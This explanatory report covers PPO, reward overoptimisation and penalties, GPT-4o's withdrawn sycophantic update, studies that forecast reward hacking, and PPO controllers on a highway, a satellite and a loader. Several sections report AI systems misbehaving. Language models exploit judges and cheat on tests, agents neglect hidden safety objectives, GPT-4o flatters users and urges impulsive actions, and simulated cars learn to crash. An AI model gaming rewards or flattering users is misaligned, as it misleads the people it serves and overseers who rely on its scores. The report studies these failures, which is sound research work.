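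Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may give long answers high scores even where the extra length no longer helps. Designers often fix such faults by adding terms to the reward, as with the length penalty for Meta's advertising model and the extra terms for the satellite controller, but each added term is also a proxy for what the designers want.

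The pattern has also appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a checklist of criteria. On a medical test outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

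*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of preference data to the picture. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference policy gains nothing. Doubling log M means squaring M, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million, and improves performance by only about 41 per cent. The experiments used best-of-n and a related method rather than PPO, so the point at which PPO stops gaining may differ.

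### When a KL penalty protects

Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on how large the reward's rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value.

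A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference policy by occasionally producing answers whose scores are far too high. Suppose the reference policy produces answers scoring about 10,000 with probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds 10 to the average reward and about 0.02 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. If answers scoring a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸, raising it to one in 100,000 also adds 10 to the average, but only 0.0003 nats of divergence. The more extreme the error, the less the policy has to diverge to exploit it. If the reward instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 requires at least 50 nats.

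Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit and the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The result depends on that independence. If a reward model scores excellent answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

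Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one model overrated, but found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore suspect that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, caused the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also stress that their theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and does not show that training will find them.

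Capping the reward rules out heavy tails, but a model can still exploit it. Many language models now train on rewards of 1 or 0, depending on whether an answer passes a test. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, passes by cheating 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. The policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Correct answers therefore stay 20 times as common as cheating ones, and with a weak penalty about 95 per cent of the model's answers end up correct and 5 per cent cheat. Without the penalty, either kind of answer could crowd out the other by the end of training.

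The penalty that keeps the model close to the reference mixture can help or hurt. In one setting from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little penalty suppressed the exploit and reached an accuracy of 0.978. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 pulled the model back towards the reference mixture and cut accuracy to 0.821. In other settings the exploit took over completely, and the reference mixture would have been better.

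### Penalising the states a policy reaches

The usual penalty compares a policy's action probabilities with the original policy's in each state. A policy can stay close by that measure and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an insulin controller. If a new policy gives slightly less insulin than the original at each decision, each action looks similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

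One proposal penalises differences between the new and original policies' *occupancy measures*, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. It also replaces KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the original, χ² weights that state by roughly 100, while KL divergence weights it by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.

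Their theorem starts from a proxy with correlation r to the true reward over the states and actions of the original policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

with each gain measured in standard deviations of its reward under the original policy. At r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, a proxy gain of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 1 at the same distance guarantees nothing, because the bound is negative. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee of this kind.

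They trained policies with PPO on five tasks, using five runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
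| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy reward without a penalty made every policy much worse than the original. The usual penalty on actions prevented this but brought no real improvement on the pandemic and insulin tasks. Penalising occupancy brought the insulin controller close to one trained on the true reward. On the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth of the possible gain, presumably because a good policy there is very different from the original. The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, so the results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work.

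For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the state is the prompt, which the policy cannot affect, and the action is the whole answer. They differ when a language model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect the states it encounters later.

The insulin task also illustrates that a reward is wrong only relative to a purpose. Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true reward and a measure that prioritised insulin cost as the proxy. Pan and colleagues had used the same kind of task with health risk as the proxy and the patient's total costs as the true reward.

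### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model using a faulty combination of rewards. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

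OpenAI says it trained the model with reinforcement learning but does not name the algorithm, so the case is evidence about rewards rather than about PPO. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing only the weights given to different reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.76 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

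The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But such user trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so they shared its weakness. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because the user trials had gone well, a decision it later called wrong. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

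### Predicting exploitation before training

Several studies from 2026 try to predict reward exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using GRPO with clipping and no KL penalty. Another language model judged its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single opening brace.

One study multiplied how often the starting model produced each worthless pattern by how often the judge accepted it, to estimate how often the pattern would be rewarded. At 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time receives about three rewards per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern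 in only six of the 12.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while another with an accuracy of 0.933 was exploited in one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers an explanation, arguing that training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, so the proxy's accuracy on those answers is what matters.

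The forecast covers only the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues already knew about. Those patterns were so rare in the original model that the researchers had to add them during fine-tuning to get any exploitation within 300 steps. Fine-tuning can also introduce cheating by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) found that if 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contain cheating, it can resurface during reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models earned high visible rewards in small test worlds while neglecting hidden safety objectives, even before any training on the task. Reinforcement learning did not correct this.

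It is harder to predict when a model will start cheating than which exploit it will use. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with exploitable tests. They defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its answers. A model that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and varied between repeated runs.

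Deng and colleagues' simulator learns from a few training runs how cheating on one problem spreads to others. After ten runs with a small model, it predicted the median onset of cheating in a larger model with an error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to choose problem orders that roughly doubled the time before onset. But the runs it learns from must use the same environment and problems, so it cannot assess a reward that nobody has yet trained on.

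Getting a warning of cheating during training takes less preparation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score that researchers obtain by probing the model as it trains. Models that cheated less than 5 per cent of the time but had high scores were cheating 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25 per cent for models that had low scores but already cheated 15 to 30 per cent of the time.

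For a new reward, developers usually lack the measurements that these forecasts need. Fitting α and β in Gao and colleagues' formula requires completed runs and a trustworthy gold score, and a team that could easily obtain such a score would have little need for a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound requires the correlation between the proxy and a true reward that may be impossible to measure. Extrapolating from small trial runs is also unreliable. In the traffic task, nothing in the small networks' behavior indicated that larger ones would block the ramp.

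## Results on vehicles, robots and a satellite

The policies in the traffic, insulin and pandemic experiments ran only in simulators. Other policies trained with PPO have controlled cars on a public highway, a satellite in orbit and a five-tonne loader. In these three deployments the engineers froze the weights beforehand, so the results depend on what the policy had already learned and on the equipment around it.

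### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly can make the next driver brake harder, and a wave of stopped cars then travels backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for the cars behind it. In November 2022 CIRCLES, a research consortium, put 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to test whether automated speed control could do this in real traffic. As of 2023, this was the largest field test of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained the controller with PPO and describe it in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*.

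Human drivers steered the cars, while the policy set the maximum speed and the following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds) on the Nissan Rogue's own adaptive cruise control. The factory system then handled acceleration and braking. This gave the policy less influence over the car than direct control would have, but it kept the manufacturer's safety features and allowed nearly 100 cars to take part instead of a few.

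The policy had little information about the road. It received the car's own speed and recent accelerations, and a signal for whether another car was within about 80 metres, but not the distance to that car. A central server supplied a target speed based on traffic data about three minutes old.

For training, Jang and colleagues built a fast simulator with a single lane. The first car replayed speeds that an instrumented car had recorded on Interstate 24. The controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind, whose reactions made waves grow as they do in real traffic. The final reward at each step was

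r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − c₃F − c₄G

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v\* the server's target speed. F is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the cars behind it. G is 1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty.

The team reached this formula after several failures like those in the previous section. The first version contained only penalties for the controlled car's own fuel use and acceleration, so the simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, for example, a full drive of 1,000 steps would score −500, while a crash after 20 steps would score −10. Adding 1 point per step and a penalty for bad gaps did not stop the crashes, and most of the resulting policies used more fuel than ordinary driving.

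The crashes ended when the team added the fuel use of all the cars behind to the reward and lengthened the policy's time horizon. The new policy improved fuel economy across the group by 20 per cent, but it always kept the largest gap that the rules allowed. The team corrected this with a small penalty on the gap. All of this happened in simulation, so the faulty rewards only delayed the work.

### Two policies joined at 60 mph

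No single policy worked well in every kind of traffic. The table gives average fuel economy and speed in three simulated scenarios, with 4 per cent of the cars controlled.

| Simulated traffic | No control | Low-speed policy | High-speed policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg, 11.6 mph | 36.0 mpg, 12.7 mph | 33.9 mpg, 12.0 mph | 34.6 mpg, 12.7 mph |
| Braking wave | 37.9 mpg, 40.1 mph | 46.5 mpg, 39.5 mph | 37.4 mpg, 40.2 mph | 46.0 mpg, 39.3 mph |
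| Free-flowing | 36.9 mpg, 71.9 mph | 49.2 mpg, 52.1 mph | 36.8 mpg, 72.1 mph | 36.8 mpg, 72.1 mph |

The low-speed policy was better in congestion, but it slowed free-flowing traffic by 27.5 per cent, or by 34 per cent with a second version of the server's speed plan. It saved fuel on an open road only by making cars drive slower, and few drivers would accept 52 mph on an empty highway. The team therefore used the low-speed policy below 60 mph and the high-speed policy above it. The combination kept most of the benefit in a braking wave but gave up the fuel savings in free-flowing traffic.

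Jang and colleagues report that fuel economy improved by about 9 per cent in a simulated congested scenario based on recorded traffic. In the scenarios above, the combined policy gained 21 per cent in the braking wave, 3 per cent in the bottleneck and nothing in free flow. The saving over a whole morning therefore depends heavily on how much of each kind of traffic there is.

### Limits and faults on the road

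The engineers limited the policy's requested speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. They set the first limits because drivers had complained about comfort, and the second to keep the commands within a range that the team considered safe.

Even a simple input to the policy, such as the car's acceleration, could differ between the simulator and the car. The team estimated acceleration by averaging four successive changes in speed instead of reading it directly from the vehicle's data network. They also fed identical inputs to the original network and the version installed in the cars to check that the conversion had not altered its outputs.

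Test drives uncovered many further bugs, and some problems appeared only during the week of the experiment.

| Day | Cars using the policy | Problems listed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, while over 80 used factory cruise control | Slow response from the cruise control, missing or default target speeds, unreliable direction detection, a speed setting of 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday | 8, with the main fleet off the road because of bad weather | None |
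| Wednesday | Over 80, plus 10 testing changes | Some eastbound stretches identified as westbound, server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | Over 80, plus 10 testing changes | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 | None |

The morning queues formed only on the westbound side, where the policy was supposed to act, so the software had to determine the car's direction. The first version checked whether the car's latitude was increasing. In standstill traffic, small GPS errors could make a stationary car appear to move backwards, and the policy switched off. The final version compared the car's position with a map and took a vote over the last ten comparisons. Thursday's fault came from a database query whose computing demands grew exponentially. The team stored the query's results for reuse, which made responses over 100 times faster.

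Most of these faults were in the servers, direction detection and the link to the cruise control, so a better training algorithm would not have prevented them. The log is weaker evidence about the policy, because a server failure is easy to notice but a slightly poor choice of speed may look like ordinary driving.

### Why the highway result is only suggestive

Cameras on poles along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. The team estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the road's slope. But nobody knows how traffic would have moved on those mornings without the controlled cars. Traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison of days with and without them, and bad weather affected Tuesday, the only day without the main fleet.

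Jang and colleagues therefore used distance as a proxy, grouping vehicles in 50-metre steps by how far they were behind the nearest active controlled car. The data came from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had a lower average speed, less variation in speed and lower fuel use than those further back.

On Friday, the researchers also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic. The measure was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres away. On a plot of speed against acceleration, this corresponds to an area about 16 per cent smaller for the nearer vehicles.

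Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible. The test drivers kept to assigned lanes and returned to base once the traffic had cleared. Vehicles far from any controlled car may therefore have been in lighter, faster traffic for reasons unrelated to the policy. Each distance group contained over 2.5 million data points, which makes the averages precise but does not remove this kind of bias.

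Another weakness of the fuel result is that it measures consumption at each instant rather than per mile. A car that burns 1.2 gallons an hour at 40 mph uses more fuel each hour than one that burns 1 gallon an hour at 30 mph, but it gets 33 miles per gallon instead of 30. Since vehicles near the controlled cars were slower, some of the difference in fuel use would have appeared without smoothing.

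Jang and colleagues say their findings are preliminary and may change with further analysis. Switching the policy on and off at random times over many mornings would be a fairer test, because the traffic in the two conditions would then differ only by chance.

### A satellite controller trained in simulation

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based controller for turning a satellite to a commanded orientation. Universities in Würzburg and Berlin developed the 4.2-kilogram satellite, InnoCube, which entered orbit in January 2025. It turns by speeding up or slowing down one of three *reaction wheels*, which makes its body rotate in the opposite direction. Success is much easier to judge here than in smoothing traffic, because the satellite either reaches the commanded orientation or does not.

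The LeLaR satellite controller was trained with SkipPPO, a variant of PPO that its developers created because the satellite's two steering systems work at very different speeds. The wheels act within seconds, but the coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, known as *magnetorquers*, take far longer to have a noticeable effect. SkipPPO can hold a coil command fixed for several steps and credit it with all the reward earned in the meantime. The network that controls the wheels skipped no steps, so its training was close to ordinary PPO. The clip range was the usual 0.2, and the KL threshold was also 0.2, which is 20 times TRPO's usual limit.

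Only the network that controlled the wheels flew on the satellite. The coils were originally meant to keep the wheels out of a speed range in which the wheels were unreliable, but testing this would have taken more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). Radio contact lasted at most 12 minutes at a time, and operators later limited unsupervised experiments to 15 minutes.

Djebko and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15 per cent on each axis and adding sensor noise based on measurements from a cooled vacuum chamber. The reward was highest when the satellite was within about 1 degree of its target and barely rotating, and lowest when it was turning away from it. The finished network is small enough to compute a command in 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40-megahertz processor, and it does so once a second.

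### The first manoeuvre and the retraining

Shortly after launch, the operators tightened the safety limits. In training, the wheels could spin at up to 16,400 revolutions per minute (rpm). In the first test, the limit was 1,000 rpm for two wheels and 500 for the third, and the wheels could change speed only about 15 per cent as fast as in training. The software reduced any command that exceeded a limit to that limit.

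The policy had never trained with such restrictions, but the team tested it anyway. On 30 October 2025 the satellite started about 149 degrees from its target orientation, rotating at up to 2.3 degrees per second. After 114 seconds, the estimated error was below 1 degree on all three axes, and it stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

The safety software would also shut the controller down if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. The policy had trained without a speed limit, so it might exceed this rate during a large turn. Djebko and colleagues therefore trained it for another billion steps with the new limits in the simulator and a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second. They also penalized abrupt changes in the commands, because the policy might otherwise have exploited the new reward by switching rapidly between extremes.

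The engineers then uploaded the retrained policy to the satellite as a file of about 105 kilobytes.

### Faults that the simulator did not contain

The real wheels had several problems that the simulator did not reproduce. After power-up, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel. At low speeds, the measured wheel speed could suddenly jump by more than 150 rpm while the satellite's orientation stayed the same. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding.

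The policy coped with all of these faults. On 13 December the three wheels started at different times, and the satellite still settled within 58 seconds. On 8 December one wheel twice ignored commands for several seconds and then sped up suddenly, which delayed the manoeuvre but did not prevent it. Djebko and colleagues could have added the faults to the simulator and retrained the policy, but they wanted to test whether it could handle unexpected conditions.

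Part of this robustness probably comes from feedback, because the policy receives a new estimate of the error every second and can keep correcting until the wheel responds. A fault that made the orientation estimate wrong would be more dangerous, and it would not have shown up in these tests. InnoCube had no sufficiently accurate absolute reference, such as a camera that tracks stars, so the team calculated its orientation by adding up the rotation rates from its gyroscopes. If those rates were off by 0.01 degrees per second, the true orientation would drift by almost 3 degrees in 276 seconds while the recorded error stayed near zero. The reported accuracy is therefore relative to the satellite's own estimate of its orientation.

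### LeLaR against the existing controller

InnoCube already had a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which commands the wheels in proportion to the remaining error and to the satellite's current rate of rotation. Djebko and colleagues gave both controllers the same two series of commands and counted a manoeuvre as settled if the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

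| Series | LeLaR settled | Time taken | PD controller settled | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly identical turns | 7 of 7 | 44–96 seconds | 3 of 7 | 66–74 seconds |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 52–124 seconds | 2 of 6 | 78 and 134 seconds |

A difference of 13 to 5 is unlikely to be luck. But the PD controller's designers never aimed for 1-degree accuracy. The satellite's most demanding original task, pointing a reflector at a laser station on the ground, allowed an error of 17 degrees. The designers tuned the controller by hand in simulation and did not adjust it after launch. LeLaR trained for over a billion steps with a reward that singled out errors below about 1 degree.

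Djebko and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a comparison with a properly tuned classical controller. So far, their results show only that LeLaR was more accurate than InnoCube's existing PD controller. The PD controller's wheel commands were generally smoother.

### The safety cage

The team surrounded both controllers with a *safety cage*, a set of fixed rules that do not depend on how a controller works. One part is the limits on wheel speed and acceleration, which also restrict how fast the satellite can rotate, even if the controller always commands the maximum. The other part is a monitoring program that runs separately from the controller and compares the satellite's measurements with limits set by the operators. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the monitor disables the controller and the satellite stops issuing wheel commands. An operator then has to reset the system.

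The rules came from an analysis of what could end the mission. Fast rotation might bend the satellite's flexible antennas or interrupt radio contact. A corrupted network file might crash the software, so the satellite never loads an uploaded file automatically when it restarts.

Switching off the controller is safe for InnoCube because solar panels cover all four of its long sides and generate enough power even while it tumbles. It would be much riskier in a car at 70 mph. The retrained policy never did anything that would have triggered the monitor, so the flights are good evidence of how the policy behaves but say little about how well the safeguards would handle a real failure.

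### A loader on two wheels

A loader balancing on two wheels has no such safe state. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, used PPO to train a five-tonne John Deere loader to rock back and forth, swing up onto its front wheels, balance, drive and land. They divided the task among four policies and wrote simple rules for switching between them. For example, the balancing policy takes over from the swing-up policy when the machine has tilted forward 30 degrees.

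The team spent most of their effort making the simulator realistic. Hydraulic drives respond with delays that are hard to describe in equations, so they recorded the real machine for an hour and a half while it carried out varied commands, and trained a separate network to predict the wheel speed from recent commands and speeds. Another 20 minutes of data, recorded while the machine was balancing, improved the result slightly. They also had to add noise to the simulated sensors, because policies trained without it did not work reliably on the real loader.

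Lorentz and colleagues report how often the real machine succeeded, which is unusual. They varied the angle of the loader's arm, which the policy could not observe. In training, this angle had ranged from 29 to 31 degrees.

| Arm angle | Relation to training | Successful swing-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 28° | 1° below the range | 11 of 11 |
| 31° | At the upper limit | 12 of 12 |
| 34° | 3° above the range | 11 of 14 |

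In all three failures, the loader tipped too far and the bucket touched the ground. The researchers attribute this to the raised arm, which makes the machine harder to slow down. A small step outside the training range in one direction caused no failures, but a larger step in the other direction caused failures in about a fifth of attempts. All 23 attempts at the two lower angles succeeded, but with so few attempts the true failure rate there could still be about 12 per cent.

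The team protected the machine with a bar at the back and small wheels on the bucket. They left both out of the simulator so the policy could not learn to rely on them.

The tests also measured part of the sim-to-real gap. While balancing in place, the real loader tilted about 2 degrees less on average than the simulated one and swayed by 1.6 degrees in each direction. When the arm moved during balancing, the real loader swayed less than the simulated one, so the gap did not always make the real task harder.

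A model predictive controller, which continuously replans its movements, balanced equally well but lost its balance when the target wheel speed rose above 3.5 radians per second. The PPO policy could follow targets up to 4 radians per second, the highest value in its training. The model predictive controller swayed less than the PPO policy at the fastest spinning speeds. The PPO policy drove over bumps 75 centimetres high, although it had trained only on flat ground. The model predictive controller kept its balance there but could not get over the first bump, and the team had not adapted it to rough terrain. As with the satellite, the comparison depends partly on how much work went into each controller.

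### Racing drones and walking robots

Drone racing provides a clearer comparison, because human champions have a strong incentive to perform at their best. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported races between three champions and Swift, a drone whose policy they trained with PPO. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. It lost four after colliding with its opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because it was slower.

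To reach this performance, Kaufmann and colleagues had to supplement simulation with data from real flights. They modelled how the drone's real movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, then continued training with these corrections. The result is impressive for a sport in which crashes are normal, but collisions in eight out of 25 flights would be unacceptable for a drone that inspects bridges. Its designers would need a reward that gives more weight to caution relative to speed.

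Research on legged robots shows why the algorithm behind a result is worth checking. The loader's learned model of its drive follows 2019 work by Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, but they trained their policy with TRPO. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues used PPO for ANYmal, but only to train a "teacher" policy that received perfect information about the simulated ground. They then trained a second network to imitate the teacher using the robot's imperfect sensors. This second network controlled the real robot, which completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling.

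Companies use ANYmal, a commercial robot, for industrial inspection. But the hike tested a research controller on one route, so it doesn't show how the robots perform for customers. Showing that would require data from many machines over months of ordinary work.

### How much operation the results represent

In a 2024 survey, Chen Tang and colleagues graded real-world results in robot learning from 0, for work tested only in simulation, to 5, for commercial products. Levels 1 and 2 cover laboratory tests, level 3 covers confined real-world conditions and level 4 covers diverse, representative ones. None of the controllers described above was part of a commercial product when tested, so none qualifies for level 5. The highway and satellite tests fit level 3 best. Both took place in real operating conditions, but the highway test was limited to a few miles of road and the satellite experiments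 to 15 minutes or less.

Each result comes from a short period of operation. LeLaR's 13 manoeuvres in the comparison took about 29 minutes in total. On Interstate 24, the total would be 780 car-hours if the policy had run for three hours a day in 80 cars on Wednesday, 80 on Thursday and 100 on Friday. The true figure is probably much lower, because the policy was active in only one direction.

Even the full 780 hours would be too little driving to measure the rate of rare accidents. At an average of 40 mph, the cars would have covered about 31,000 miles. If none had crashed, the true rate could still be about one crash every 10,000 miles. Jang and colleagues do not report how many miles the policy controlled or how often drivers took over, which an operator would need to know before a longer trial.

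The record is also incomplete on abandoned designs, although these projects disclose more of them than most. Besides the early policies that crashed in simulation, the highway team developed a controller that imitated another one that had better traffic information. It saved an average of 14.5 per cent of energy across ten simulated scenarios, but the team never deployed it. The team also didn't deploy a two-level reinforcement learning controller or the earlier version of its PPO policy, which set the acceleration directly. The published results don't show whether any of these would have worked better on the road.

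An earlier project, HOPAS, planned to run a reinforcement learning policy on OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite, to adjust the commands of a conventional controller. According to Djebko and colleagues, full control by the policy never got beyond simulation and ground tests. A count of completed demonstrations in orbit would include only LeLaR.

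## PPO in language models and other software products

A company can test a software policy more rigorously than the highway team could test its controller, because it can give different versions to two randomly chosen groups of customers at the same time. Meta ran such a test in 2024 on a language model it had trained with PPO to write advertisements. Since then, developers of language models have changed PPO considerably, partly to save memory and to stop training runs from collapsing.

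### Tokens, scores and penalties

According to Lambert, PPO needs four networks to train a language model with tokens as actions: the model itself, the reference policy, the reward model, and a critic that, after each token, predicts the final score. The critic is usually another large language model, so it takes a lot of memory.

The reward model gives one score at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Suppose a three-token answer scores 2.0 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. If the log ratios of the policy's token probabilities to the reference policy's are 0.5, −0.1 and 1.2, the rewards for the three tokens are −0.05, 0.01 and 2.0 − 0.12 = 1.88. PPO estimates an advantage for each token from these rewards and clips each token's probability ratio as usual.

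An answer cut off by the length limit can get an unpredictable score, because it differs from the answers the reward model was trained on. Lambert recommends scoring only finished answers and giving the others a fixed penalty.

Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in March 2022. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the computing time used for reinforcement learning with the time used for the initial training on text. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as the initial training. For Beam, a model that Reflection AI introduced in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 processors for four weeks, and a collapse in a run of that size is very expensive.

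### GRPO drops the critic

DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, the critic-free variant of PPO. It compares a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of eight answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Lambert notes that this has a drawback, since a single success on a very hard problem may be exactly what the model should learn from. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

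GRPO has no critic, so it uses less memory than PPO and avoids having a critic that falls behind the policy. But it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed proof becomes less probable along with the mistake that followed it. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping rule, as *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so it has the same weaknesses from clipping.

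### Two programs with different probabilities

Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The policy that generates the data therefore differs from the one being trained, even before the first update. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the generating program and 0 in the training program.

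Such extreme cases are rare. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in a batch is small, although the largest can reach 1.0. But in *LongCat-Next* (2026), collapses often began with just one or a few tokens that had a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and as low as 0.01 in the training program. The other tokens in the same answer differed by only about 0.001.

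The mismatch is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through, and the effect spreads through all later layers. Long answers add to the mismatch. Reasoning models can write more than 100,000 tokens per answer, so many systems keep generating while training continues, and some answers come from outdated weights.

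PPO's probability ratio has become useful here for a reason that the 2017 paper did not discuss. Schulman and colleagues introduced the ratio so that PPO could take several steps on one batch. With a single step per batch, it would be needed only if the two programs disagreed. In real systems they do, and developers use a similar ratio to correct for it. They multiply each token's gradient by

k = probability in the training program ÷ probability in the generating program

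This corrects the average for the next token, given the text before it. But a few huge values of k can dominate the batch. Yu and colleagues showed that

k = p + (1 − p)e^δ

where p is the token's probability in the training program and δ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for that token. If δ = 1, a token with p = 0.1 has a weight of 2.55, while one with p = 0.99 has a weight of 1.02. The same disagreement between the programs thus has a much larger effect on tokens the model considers unlikely. On one mixture-of-experts model, the exact correction made Yu and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the gradient more than 20 times as large as without it.

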